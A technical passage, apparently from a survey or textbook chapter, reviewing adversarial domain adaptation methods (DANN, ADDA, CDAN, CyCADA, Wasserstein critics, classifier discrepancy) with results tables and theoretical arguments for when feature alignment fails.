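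Ganin and colleagues compared DANN with subspace alignment, an older method that keeps a network's features fixed and learns a mapping between the main directions in which the two domains vary. They chose the older method's most important setting by its accuracy on the target domain, which gave it an advantage over DANN. It still raised accuracy by only 4.7 points on MNIST-M, and slightly reduced accuracy on SVHN when the source was synthetic numbers.

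The size of the gains is less certain, because the paper gives only one accuracy for each digit or sign task and does not report how much accuracy varies between runs. The earlier paper by Ganin and Lempitsky reports different figures for the same pairs. From SVHN to MNIST, accuracy rose 12 points, from 59.2% to 71.1%, which closed 29% of the gap. In the later paper, it rose 19 points and closed 43%. On MNIST-M, the gain was about 24 points in both papers.

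The Office-31 networks started from AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet. On the transfer from Amazon to Webcam, two recent methods that matched the average features of the domains had scored 61.8% and 68.5%. The source-only network scored 64.2%, beating one of them without any adaptation. On the other two pairs, which involve webcam shots and digital SLR photographs, accuracy was already high, and DANN raised it from 96.1% to 96.4% in one direction and from 97.8% to 99.2% in the other. In these tests, DANN could train on all the unlabelled target images, including the ones used to measure its accuracy.

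On Office-31, target accuracy fell slightly late in training while source accuracy was still rising. The drop was much larger when the researchers switched off the domain classifier, so they concluded that their method acts as a regularizer, limiting overfitting to the source. Part of the gain from 64.2% to 73.0% may therefore come from reduced overfitting.

The same paper applies the method to matching pictures of a person taken by different cameras, where the network outputs a description of each picture instead of a class. Adversarial training improved matching in all eight pairs of datasets, and did so considerably in pairs that included PRID, the dataset least like the others.

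### The failure from MNIST to SVHN

DANN did not improve on the source-only network when the source was MNIST and the target was SVHN. The source-only network classified about 25% of the house-number digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing evenly among ten digits. Subspace alignment also failed, and Ganin and colleagues knew of no unsupervised method that could adapt from MNIST to SVHN.

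The researchers note that SVHN is more varied than MNIST, so a network trained on it learns features that also work reasonably well on MNIST. Training on MNIST does not push a network to learn features that ignore clutter. In plots of the features before adaptation, the two domains were strongly separated for the MNIST-trained network and much more mixed for the SVHN-trained one. The researchers suggest that this difference probably explains why DANN worked in only one direction. That would fit with the weak gradients that a very confident domain classifier sends back, although they did not test that mechanism.

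Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) provide some evidence for the explanation in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They standardized the pixel values of every image to remove differences in overall brightness and contrast. This alone raised their source-only accuracy from MNIST to SVHN from 27.9% to 40.9%. Their own version of DANN then reached 60.6% on the standardized images. Adversarial training had originally failed in this direction, but it added almost 20 points once the domains looked more alike.

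But the same version of DANN did worse than the source-only network in the supposedly easier direction, from SVHN to MNIST. Again with standardized images, the source-only network classified 82.4% correctly and DANN only 68.3%. A varied source and well-mixed features were therefore not enough to make alignment helpful. These results are not exactly comparable with the original experiments, because Shu and colleagues used a different network, alternated updates to the domain classifier and the feature extractor instead of using a reversal layer, and chose their settings with 1,000 labelled target images.

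Later tables list DANN at 35.7% from MNIST to SVHN. The original result was about 25%, with no gain, so the later figure presumably comes from another implementation.

The unlabelled house numbers did contain enough information for adaptation. Shu and colleagues added the assumption that images of one class form a cluster in the target domain, and reached 54.5% accuracy on ordinary images and 76.5% on standardized ones. *Virtual Mixup Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) reports 88.1% and 95.1% in two sets of experiments. Wilson and Cook mention a method that reached 97.0%, but only with a tuning procedure developed for this problem. They also note that few papers report results in this direction, so published averages over digit tasks probably make adaptation look easier than it is.

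### What t-SNE plots can show

Ganin and colleagues also plot the source and target features. Before adaptation, the two sets often form separate groups, and afterwards they overlap much more. The researchers report a strong correspondence between this overlap and accuracy on the target domain.

The plots use t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. They are reasonable evidence that training changed the features and brought many target images closer to source images. They are much weaker evidence that the features are domain-invariant or that the classifier will be accurate.

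Colouring the points by domain doesn't show which class each point belongs to. If every drawn horse landed among the photographed dogs and every drawn dog among the photographed horses, the colours would overlap perfectly and the classifier would be wrong about every drawing. *Towards Stable and Comprehensive Domain Alignment* (2020) shows a less extreme mismatch in its plots of SVHN and MNIST features. After training with DANN, the two domains overlap but the boundaries between the digits are vague.

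Distances in a t-SNE plot can also mislead. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) repeats the established advice not to read the distance between plotted clusters as their distance in the original space. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that even a perfectly clustered plot doesn't reveal how strongly the original data were clustered.

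Their proof relies on how t-SNE measures closeness. For each point i, t-SNE gives every other point j a share of closeness proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two points and σ is a scale chosen for point i. Adding a constant C to all the squared distances multiplies every term by exp(−C/2σ²), which cancels when t-SNE divides by the total. Suppose squared distances are 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters, so that the distances differ by a factor of 3. Adding 100 changes the squared distances to 101 and 109, and the factor falls to 1.04, but the possible t-SNE plots are exactly the same. Two clearly separated colours could therefore come from domains that hardly differ.

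A t-SNE plot can also fail to show clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues took points from two clusters that t-SNE had displayed correctly and added a single point at the centre of the data, and the new plot no longer showed the two clusters. Overlapping colours therefore don't show that a domain classifier using all the features would fail.

Training a new domain classifier on the finished features is a more direct test of alignment, but even that doesn't predict accuracy reliably. Shu and colleagues attached the domain classifier to different layers of a DANN trained from MNIST to SVHN, and estimated how far apart the domains remained on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 0.69, for no overlap. At the layer just before the output, the estimate was 0.002, and accuracy was 98.6% on the source but only 35.0% on the target. Five layers earlier, the estimate was 0.486,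 and accuracy was 99.2% on the source and 60.3% on the target. Like the proxy A-distance, these estimates can be too low, so the features just before the output may have contained differences that the new domain classifier missed.

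## GAN-style losses and class-aware alignment

Gradient reversal trains the feature extractor to maximize the domain classifier's loss, which causes two problems. First, the gradient is small when the domain classifier is confident and correct, although this is when the features most need to change. Second, the loss is largest when the domain classifier is confidently wrong, but the features still reveal the domain in that case, because swapping the classifier's answers would make them all correct. Researchers have tried other losses for the feature extractor, some of them borrowed from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Later methods also use the image classifier's class predictions, because the overall distribution of features can match perfectly across domains even when horses in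 one domain are aligned with dogs in the other.

### Three losses for the feature extractor

The domain classifier trains in the ordinary way in all three cases below. As before, q is its estimated probability that an image comes from the target. It computes q from a score a, called the logit, as q = 1/(1 + exp(−a)). For a target image, the feature extractor can minimize any of these losses:

minimax: ln q

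inverted-label: −ln(1 − q)

domain confusion: −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q)

Suppose the domain classifier assigns probability q to a target image coming from the target domain. Gradient reversal uses the minimax loss. The inverted-label loss, which is standard in GANs, is the ordinary domain loss computed as if the image came from the source. The domain confusion loss is smallest when q is ½. The gradients of these three losses with respect to the logit are 1 − q, q and q − ½, respectively.

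| q for a target image | Minimax | Inverted-label | Domain confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

A positive gradient makes the image look more like a source image to the domain classifier. In the first row, the domain classifier gives the image a 0.01 probability of being from the source, and the inverted-label loss has a gradient 99 times as large as the minimax loss. In the last row, the domain classifier is already badly wrong, but the minimax loss still has a large gradient that makes it more wrong, and only the confusion loss moves the probability back towards 0.5.

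In *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015) proposed the confusion loss. Their training alternates between updating the domain classifier and updating the features, holding the other fixed each time. To test the features, they trained a new linear classifier on 160 images to distinguish the Amazon and Webcam domains of Office-31. It identified the domain of 99% of other images with ordinary features and 56% with features trained on the confusion loss. A more flexible classifier, or one with more training images, might have found differences that this one missed.

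Accuracy on the objects improved much less. In one experiment, the researchers had target labels for 15 of the 31 classes and tested on the other 16. The confusion loss raised average accuracy over six pairs of domains from 62.0% to 64.8%. It added only 1 point from Amazon to Webcam, but more than 6 points from Webcam to Amazon.

The inverted-label loss has a different problem. In a GAN, the real images stay the same while the generated ones change to match them. In domain adaptation with a shared feature extractor, both sets of features change. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) points out that this leads to oscillation. Once the features have changed enough to fool the domain classifier, it can reverse its answers, and the features then have to change back.

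### A separate network for target images

The 2017 paper's own method, ADDA, prevents this oscillation by keeping the source features fixed:

1. Train a feature extractor and a label predictor on the labelled source images.
2. Freeze both, and copy the feature extractor to make a second one for target images.
3. Train a domain classifier to distinguish source features from the first extractor and target features from the second. At the same time, train the second extractor with the inverted-label loss.
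4. Classify target images with the second extractor and the original label predictor.

Separate extractors let the network process the two kinds of image with different weights. But no label affects ADDA's target extractor during step 3, whereas a DANN's shared extractor still has to classify source images correctly. Only the target extractor's initial weights, copied from the source extractor, favour placing drawn horses among photographed horses. "Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation" warns that the target network can quickly reach a useless solution without careful initialization.

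They tested ADDA on MNIST, SVHN and USPS, another set of handwritten digits. The table gives accuracy on the target.

| Method | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST | SVHN to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 75.2% | 57.1% | 60.1% |
| Gradient reversal | 77.1% | 73.0% | 73.9% |
| Domain confusion | 79.1% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| CoGAN | 91.2% | 89.1% | did not converge |
| ADDA | 89.4% | 90.1% | 76.0% |

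On the two pairs with USPS, ADDA was far more accurate than gradient reversal and domain confusion, and about as accurate as CoGAN, an earlier method that trains two GANs to generate images of the two domains. ADDA's lead over gradient reversal from SVHN to MNIST is doubtful, because the figure for gradient reversal comes from Ganin and colleagues, whose source-only network was weaker. Gradient reversal improved on their source-only network by 19 points, while ADDA improved on its own by 16.

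A harder test adapted a network from colour photographs to depth images, which record how far each point is from the camera. Adaptation raised accuracy on 19 kinds of indoor object from 13.9% to 21.1%, compared with 46.8% for a network trained on labelled depth images. The paper's results for each class show that 46.8% is the share of all images classified correctly, although the paper describes all three figures as averages over the classes. If the other two figures are also shares of all images, the adapted network did worse than one that always answered "chair", which would be right 25.4% of the time.

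### Measuring distance with a critic

A domain classifier's error rate shows whether two sets of features overlap, but not how far apart they are. Suppose each image has only one feature, and it equals 0 for every source image. A domain classifier can separate the domains perfectly whether the feature equals 1 for every target image or 10 for every target image, so the proxy A-distance is 2 in both cases. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the source features must move to reproduce the target distribution. It is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second, so moving the target features from 10 to 9 reduces it.

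Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, estimate this distance with a network called a critic. The critic gives each feature vector f a score c(f), which can be any number. The distance is

W(S, T) = sup (average of c(f) over the source − average of c(f) over the target),

where the supremum is over critics whose score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between feature vectors. Without this limit, a critic could increase the difference indefinitely by multiplying all its scores. The researchers impose the limit approximately, with a penalty of

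(length of the gradient of c − 1)²

at the source features, the target features and random points on the lines between them. The critic takes five training steps for every step of the feature extractor. Each image's score then affects the loss with the same strength, however far apart the domains are, so the signal doesn't fade as it does with a confident domain classifier.

Shen and colleagues also prove a version of the error bound for classifiers whose output changes by at most K per unit of distance:

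ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2K W(S, T) + λ,

where λ is again the joint error. The factor K matters because a network can reduce W just by shrinking its features. Halving every feature halves W, but a classifier then needs twice the K to give the same answers, so the bound doesn't change.

The researchers compared methods on ten classes shared by Office-31 and Caltech-256, using fixed DeCAF features as input. Averaged over 12 pairs of domains, accuracy was 85.4% for the source-only network, 87.7% for DANN and 92.7% for the critic. A method that minimized the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the domains' average features after a fixed transformation, reached 92.0% without an adversary. Most of the critic's advantage over DANN therefore did not require adversarial training. On Amazon reviews, another method without an adversary came within 0.3 points of the critic. The researchers reported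 each method's best result from a search over settings, so a user without target labels might get lower accuracy with any of them.

### Translating the images

*CyCADA* (Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues, 2017) aligns the images as well as the features. A translation network G redraws source images in the style of the target domain, while a discriminator learns to tell the results from real target images. A classifier then trains on the translated images with their original labels.

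Fooling the discriminator doesn't require G to preserve the content of an image. It could turn a photographed 3 into a convincing handwritten 5, which would still carry the label "3". CyCADA therefore adds two losses. The cycle loss uses a second network, G′, that translates in the other direction:

average of |G′(G(x)) − x| over the source + average of |G(G′(x)) − x| over the target.

The semantic loss penalizes translations that change the label given by a fixed classifier trained on the source. The cycle loss alone is not enough, because G could turn every 3 into a 5 and G′ could turn it back. Without the semantic loss, translation from SVHN to MNIST produced errors of this kind. However, the fixed classifier is unreliable on images in the target style, and some labels still changed when the semantic loss was used without the cycle loss.

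They also tested the effect of adversarial feature alignment separately. Besides digits, they used street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA5) as the source and real street scenes from Cityscapes as the target. The network had to label every pixel. The score for each class is the number of pixels correctly given its label, divided by the number that belong to the class or were given its label. The table shows the average over classes.

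| Training | SVHN to MNIST, accuracy | GTA5 to Cityscapes, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 67.1% | 21.7 |
| Feature alignment only | not reported | 31.7 |
| Image translation only | 70.3% | 37.0 |
| Both | 90.4% | 39.5 |
| Trained on target | 99.2% | 67.4 |

Adding feature alignment to image translation gained 20 points on the digits but only 2.5 on the street scenes, where feature alignment alone had gained 10. The two methods therefore seem to correct many of the same errors on street scenes. The street-scene experiments left out the semantic loss because the computers did not have enough memory for it.

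### How matching distributions can pair the wrong classes

None of the losses on features described so far depends on which class a target image belongs to. Suppose there is one feature, f, and equal numbers of horses and dogs in each domain. Photographed horses are at 1 and photographed dogs at −1. Drawn horses are at 4 and drawn dogs at 2. The network could align the drawings with the photographs in two ways:

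| Change to the drawings | Drawn horses | Drawn dogs | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| f − 3 | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| 3 − f | −1 | 1 | 0% |

Either way, half the images in each domain are at 1 and half are at −1. The best domain classifier outputs 0.5 for every image, the Wasserstein distance is 0, and the source error is 0. The training objective therefore does not favor the first solution.

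A complete swap is unlikely because a source-only network usually does better than chance, so many target images start near the right class. Partial mixing is more plausible. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Saito, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) reports that DANN raised average accuracy on VisDA from 52.4% to 57.4% but made five of the 12 classes worse. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 51.9% on plants and from 59.1% to 44.3% on cars. Matching plants and cars to the wrong classes would produce these drops, but so could other side effects of training.

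Tzeng and colleagues had already noted in 2015 that domain confusion doesn't guarantee that classes will align. They used a few labelled target images to help align them. Unsupervised methods have to rely on the network's own predictions instead.

### Conditioning the domain classifier on predictions

Long, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, introduced the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN). Its domain classifier receives every product of a feature and a predicted class probability. If the features are f = (2, −1) and the predicted probabilities are g = (0.9, 0.1) for horse and dog, the input is their outer product:

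f ⊗ g = (1.8, −0.9, 0.2, −0.1).

The first two numbers are the features weighted by the probability of a horse, and the last two are the features weighted by the probability of a dog. This lets even a simple domain classifier use a different rule for each predicted class.

In the earlier grass example, the class cue s and the grass cue b agree in 90% of source images but only 10% of target images. A linear domain classifier that receives both can't check this and is wrong at least 30% of the time. Suppose the label predictor relies on s. With the outer product as input, a linear domain classifier can compute

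b × P(horse) − b × P(dog).

When the predictions are certain, this value is 1 if the cues agree and −1 if they don't, so the domain classifier is wrong only 10% of the time. It can then give the feature extractor a gradient for a difference it would otherwise fail to detect.

With 1,000 features and 65 classes, the outer product has 65,000 entries. When there are more than 4,096 entries, CDAN uses a shorter random approximation. It multiplies f and g by fixed random matrices R_f and R_g, each with d rows, and combines the results entry by entry:

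(1/√d) (R_f f) ⊙ (R_g g).

Long and colleagues report average accuracies on Office-Home of 46.1% for the source-only network, 57.6% for DANN and 63.8% for CDAN. They chose settings without using target labels. Joining f and g into one longer vector did not work well in their tests on Office-31, which supports their view that the products matter.

However, the products can't prevent the swap in the two-class sketch. If drawn horses are at −1, the label predictor calls them dogs, and both f and g are the same as for photographed dogs. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves a general version of this. If the domain classifier can represent any function and the label predictor is the same in both domains, CDAN and DANN have exactly the same objective. The proof has two steps:

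1. The prediction g is a function of f, so any rule based on f ⊗ g is also a rule based on f.
2. The class probabilities sum to 1, so adding up the parts of f ⊗ g for all the classes gives back f. Any rule based on f is therefore also a rule based on f ⊗ g.

CDAN's advantage must therefore come from making certain differences easier for a limited domain classifier to learn. This could still matter a lot in practice, since real domain classifiers have limited size and training time.

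### Two classifiers that disagree

The method of Saito and colleagues, maximum classifier discrepancy, has no domain classifier. Two label predictors, which start with different random weights, receive the same features. Their discrepancy on an image is

d(p₁, p₂) = (1/C) Σ |p₁ₖ − p₂ₖ|, summed over the C classes,

where p₁ₖ and p₂ₖ are their probabilities for class k. If one gives a drawing a 0.9 probability of being a horse and the other gives it 0.3, the discrepancy is ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6.

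Training repeats three steps:

1. Train the feature extractor and both predictors to classify source images.
2. Fix the feature extractor. Train the predictors to minimize their source loss minus their average discrepancy on target images.
3. Fix the predictors. Train the feature extractor to minimize their average discrepancy on target images, repeating this step n times.

Step 2 looks for target images that the two predictors can classify differently while both still fit the source labels. These images tend to lie near a class boundary or far from any source image. Step 3 moves their features to where both predictors give the same answer.

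The method closely follows the error bound, which depends on how much the disagreement between two classifiers can change across domains. If both classifiers are accurate on the source, they rarely disagree there. Half the divergence in the bound is then approximately the largest disagreement two such classifiers can have on the target, which step 2 estimates. Saito and colleagues also state that the simpler H-divergence is always at least as large as the divergence in the bound. The grass example contradicts this, because the H-divergence there is 0 and the divergence in the bound is 1.6.

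The grass example also shows the method's main limitation. A predictor that uses s and one that uses b disagree on 90% of target images. The feature extractor could reduce the discrepancy to 0 by changing b to match s, which would make both predictors right on every target image, or by changing s to match b, which would make both wrong on 90% of them.

*A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) raises the related objection that the method considers only classifiers that fit the source well, and after a very large shift these may not include the right classifier for the target.

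On VisDA, maximum classifier discrepancy reached an average of 71.9% with n = 4 and beat the source-only network in all 12 classes. Its average was 14.5 points above DANN's 57.4%, but the size of that lead depends on how well DANN was trained. Acuna and colleagues later obtained 71.7% on VisDA with DANN, before adding their own improvements. From SVHN to MNIST, maximum classifier discrepancy raised accuracy from 67.1% to 96.2%. With n = 2 it reached 94.2%, so accuracy did not depend much on n.

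### When early predictions are wrong

Methods that use predictions to align classes can reinforce their own mistakes. The source-only network in the CDAN experiments was wrong on more than half of the Office-Home target images, so many predictions are likely to be wrong early in training. Suppose the network gives a drawing of a horse a probability of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for horse. CDAN's domain classifier then compares the drawing mostly with photographed dogs. The feature extractor can fool the domain classifier by making the drawing's features more like those of the dogs, which makes the wrong prediction more confident.

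Long and colleagues tried to limit this by giving uncertain images less weight in the domain loss. Their weight is

w = 1 + exp(−H), where H = −Σ gₖ ln gₖ.

H is the entropy of the prediction. When the network is certain, H is 0 and the weight is 2. When it gives 65 classes equal probability, the weight is about 1.02, so even a completely uncertain image counts about half as much as a certain one. The weight also depends on the network's confidence, not on whether the prediction is correct. The horse image that the network gives a 0.7 probability of being a dog has a weight of 1.54, which would rise to 1.95 if that probability were 0.99.

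On Office-31, correct predictions generally had lower entropy than wrong ones, so the weights give some indication of which predictions are correct. Adding the weights raised CDAN's accuracy on Office-Home from 63.8% to 65.8%. Some of this gain may arise because the weighted loss also encourages the network to make confident predictions on target images, which can improve accuracy by itself.

In *Self-Paced Collaborative and Adversarial Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues extend an earlier method that trained on its own predicted labels for target images. They note that such training may fail if too many of those labels are wrong, especially when the domains are very different. Their version therefore starts with a few high-confidence images and gradually adds more. It also learns where to apply adversarial training, by giving a domain classifier at each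 of several depths a positive or negative weight, so that early layers can keep domain information while later ones remove it. Early features such as edges and corners may help distinguish classes even if they also reveal the domain.

### What recent methods add

Recent methods often keep an older adversarial loss and add other losses or a better network. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies CDAN to sound recordings, with recording devices as the domains. For images, *IDAL* (Gupta, Das and Sethi, 2025) starts from CDAN and adds a feature pyramid, which combines features from several layers to capture both fine detail and whole objects. It also adds the MMD loss described above, a loss that discourages predictions split between classes, and a version of MMD that uses predicted labels to compare images of the same class.

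Their average accuracies on Office-Home were:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CDAN with entropy term | 65.8% |
| Adding MMD | 72.7% |
| Adding the loss against split predictions | 73.2% |
| Adding MMD with predicted labels (full method) | 73.5% |

MMD may not be responsible for all of the almost 7-point gain in the table. The first row matches, for all 12 pairs of domains, the results that Long and colleagues published for CDAN with entropy weighting, so it evidently comes from their paper. The full method also uses the feature pyramid and a different optimizer, which could account for some of the gain. Removing only the pyramid from the full method lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 72.8%.

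None of the rows leaves out the adversarial loss, so the experiment can't show how much that loss contributes. MMD already brings the two domains' features together without a domain classifier, and the adversarial loss may add little. Measuring the adversarial loss's contribution would require retraining the full method with the adversarial strength set to zero.

Gupta and colleagues also list results on DomainNet, averaged over 30 pairs of domains. The source-only network scored 26.6%, ADDA 19.8%, DANN 26.1%, CDAN 27.7% and their own method 31.1%. Some of these figures come from earlier papers, so small differences between them mean little. But ADDA scored almost 7 points lower than the source-only network, even though it had scored higher than gradient reversal on all three digit pairs in its own paper.

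## Proofs and examples of alignment failing

Adversarial alignment trains a feature extractor to remove information about an image's domain, and the easiest way to do that is to remove all information about the image. If the extractor gives every image the same features, the source and target features have identical distributions, so any measure of the distance between them is zero, as Zhao and colleagues point out. But the features are useless for classification, because the label predictor has to give every image the same label.

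The label loss usually, but not always, prevents this. Suppose there are two equally common classes, the alignment strength is 1, and the domain classifier is always the best possible one. DANN's objective is then the label loss minus the domain loss. Features that separate the classes perfectly but also reveal the domain make both losses 0, so the objective is 0. Constant features have a label loss of 0.69 and a domain loss of 1.39, so the objective is −0.69. Training minimises the objective, so it favours the constant features over the informative ones. Features that are both accurate and invariant would lower the objective further, to −1.39, but only if they exist and training can find them.

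### A perfect alignment that gets every label wrong

Zhao and colleagues show that perfect alignment can fail even when the source error is zero. In their example, each "image" is a single number x.

| Domain | Range of x (all values equally likely) | Label is 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −1 to 0 | x > −1/2 |
| Target | 1 to 2 | x < 3/2 |

A classifier that answers 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is right about every image in both domains. Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to negative numbers and subtracts 1 from positive ones:

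z = x + 1 for source images

z = x − 1 for target images

Both sets of features are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can beat chance. But the label is 1 above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target. Whatever a classifier answers at a given z, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Every classifier h therefore satisfies

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1.

If its source error is 2%, its target error is 98%.

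Another feature extractor could use z = 2 − x for the target images. This also aligns the domains exactly, but the label is then 1 when z > 1/2 in both domains, so one classifier can label every image correctly. As with the mirrored horses and dogs, the training objective does not favor the good solution.

In this example, the bad alignment is also worse than no alignment. Without alignment, a classifier that outputs 1 on some interval of x and fits the source perfectly must have an interval that begins at −1/2. The interval can end anywhere above 0, since the source images don't determine the upper end. Wherever it ends, the classifier is wrong on at most half of the target images. With the bad alignment, a classifier that fits the source perfectly is wrong on all of them.

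This is consistent with the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues, because alignment raises the joint error λ, as it did in the grass example. For interval classifiers on x, λ is 0, but half the divergence is 1 because an interval can contain every source image and no target image. On z, half the divergence is 0 and λ is 1. The bound on target error for a classifier with no source errors is therefore 1 in both cases.

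### When the class proportions differ

A better feature extractor would have solved the problem in the example above, but if the domains contain the classes in different proportions, exact alignment causes errors with any feature extractor.

Suppose the positive class makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. The label predictor receives only the features, so if these have the same distribution in both domains, it answers "positive" equally often in both. Call this share r. A classifier that answers "positive" for a share r of images when the true share is ρ must mislabel at least |r − ρ| of them. Therefore

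ε_S + ε_T ≥ |r − 0.5| + |0.9 − r| ≥ 0.4.

A classifier that makes no errors on the source has r = 0.5, so it is wrong on at least 40% of the target. More generally, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) prove in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* that with exact alignment and no source errors, the target error is at least the difference between the source and target class proportions.

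The argument extends to imperfect alignment. By the definition of the H-divergence, the share of "positive" answers can differ between the domains by at most half of d_H, so

ε_S + ε_T ≥ |ρ_S − ρ_T| − ½ d_H,

where ρ_S and ρ_T are the true shares of the positive class. A classifier can make no errors here only if half the divergence is at least 0.4, which means that a domain classifier can be right at least 70% of the time. Training that pushes the domain classifier below 70% is therefore working against a correct solution.

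Zhao and colleagues prove a version that uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To compare distributions P and Q, it first takes their average M:

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ p log₂(p/m).

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Its square root, d_JS, behaves like a distance. If the class proportions are at least as far apart as the features by this measure, then

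ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(class proportions) − d_JS(features))².

The proof follows the class proportions from one domain to the other:

1. The distance between the true proportions in the source and target is at most the sum of three distances: from the true to the predicted proportions in the source, from the source predictions to the target predictions, and from the predicted to the true proportions in the target.
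2. Predictions depend only on the features, so the predicted proportions can't be further apart than the features are.
3. Within each domain, the distance between true and predicted proportions is at most the square root of the error.

If one class makes up 50% of one domain and 90% of the other, D_JS is 0.147. With exactly aligned features, the theorem then guarantees that the two errors add up to at least 0.073, or about 7 percentage points, while the direct argument guarantees 40. With two classes and exact alignment, the Jensen-Shannon bound is at most half the direct one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest. In their own example with x and z, the classes are balanced in both domains, so the bound is 0, although the errors add up to 1.

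More complex architectures don't avoid the problem. Zhao and colleagues show that their bound also holds when the two domains have separate feature extractors, as in ADDA. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to any number of classes and to CDAN, whose domain classifier also receives the class predictions.

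*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proves that if class proportions differ between domains, the overall distribution of features and the distribution within each class can't both match across domains. The proof assumes that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. With two classes, this means that the classes have different feature distributions. Suppose half of the source images and 90% of the target images are positive, and every positive image has a feature of 1 and every negative image a feature of 0. Each class then has the same features in both domains, but a domain classifier would detect that 1 is more common in the target, and adversarial training would try to remove that difference.

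### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training DANN on four pairings of the digit collections MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose class proportions differ. They converted all the images to 16 × 16 greyscale so one network could process them. Accuracy on the target rose rapidly in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source training images continued to improve. They conclude that training the feature extractor and domain classifier for too long can reduce target accuracy when class proportions differ.

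These curves fit the theory but don't establish the cause, because overfitting to the source can also make target accuracy fall late in training, as the tests on Office-31 suggested. Tachet des Combes and colleagues later ran a better test on digits with deliberately unbalanced classes, correcting for the class proportions and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. DANN's accuracy fell after a few epochs, but it rose steadily when they weighted the source classes to match the target. This is much stronger evidence that mismatched proportions caused the drop.

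### Missing overlap and lost information

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) raise two further objections in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. In their first example, each image consists of two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, between −1 and 1. The label is 1 when x₂ is positive. The two coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target.

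Suppose the feature extractor can keep only one coordinate. Each coordinate is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both domains, so either choice gives perfect alignment. Either choice also allows perfect classification of the source, because x₁ is negative there exactly when x₂ is positive. But in this extreme form of the grass example, keeping x₂ gives no errors on the target, while keeping x₁ misclassifies every target example.

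In this example, the relation between the full image and its label is the same in both domains, and there is a feature that is both invariant and accurate. But the source contains no images whose coordinates have the same sign, so we can't tell from its labels which coordinate matters. A single labelled target image would be enough to tell.

If the source did cover every kind of target image, a learner could in principle rely on the source labels without making the distributions equal. Johansson and colleagues therefore argue that alignment penalizes the wrong thing. They compare a problem in which the source covers the whole target with one in which it misses part of it. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is smaller in the second problem, although only the first is solvable without further assumptions. They propose a measure of missing coverage instead. Let A be the set of feature values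 where the source density is below a small threshold and the target density is at least as high as the source density. The measure is

P_T(A) − P_S(A),

the extra probability that the target has in this poorly covered region. It is 0 in the first problem and 0.33 in the second.

Their bound on the target error is the sum of a weighted source error, this coverage gap, and a term for information the feature extractor loses. Information loss matters when the extractor gives different images the same features. In Zhao and colleagues' example, x = −0.25 and x = 1.75 both become z = 0.75, but the first has label 1 and the second has label 0. The relation between x and the label was the same in both domains, but the feature extractor created a conditional shift by merging these points.

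An invertible feature extractor never merges two images, so it would make the last term zero, but it also couldn't create overlap between domains that had none. Aligning such domains therefore requires merging images, and only target labels can show whether the merged images belong to the same class. Johansson and colleagues suggest training the features so that the image can be approximately reconstructed from them, which should limit how much information the features lose.

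Without overlap, the guarantee no longer holds, but alignment may still work. Plain MNIST digits and the colourful digits of MNIST-M have essentially no images in common, yet DANN greatly improves accuracy on MNIST-M. Johansson and colleagues take this as a sign that suitable invariant features exist for that pair.

Another experiment tested the effect of changing the class proportions. The source was always MNIST, and more and more digit classes were removed from the target. When the target was also MNIST, a source-only network should do well, since the source covers every remaining image, but DANN's accuracy fell steadily as classes were removed. When the target was MNIST-M, DANN helped while few classes were missing but eventually did no better than the source-only network.

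The features still contained the information needed to recognize the target digits. When the researchers froze DANN's features and trained a new label predictor on target labels, the predictor was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on the target domain. The new predictor didn't have to classify source images, so it could undo wrong matches between the domains. DANN's errors in this experiment therefore came mainly from placing target digits among the wrong source digits.

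### Relaxed alignment

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues propose replacing exact alignment with a weaker requirement. At every feature value z, the target density may be at most 1 + β times the source density:

p_T(z) / p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β.

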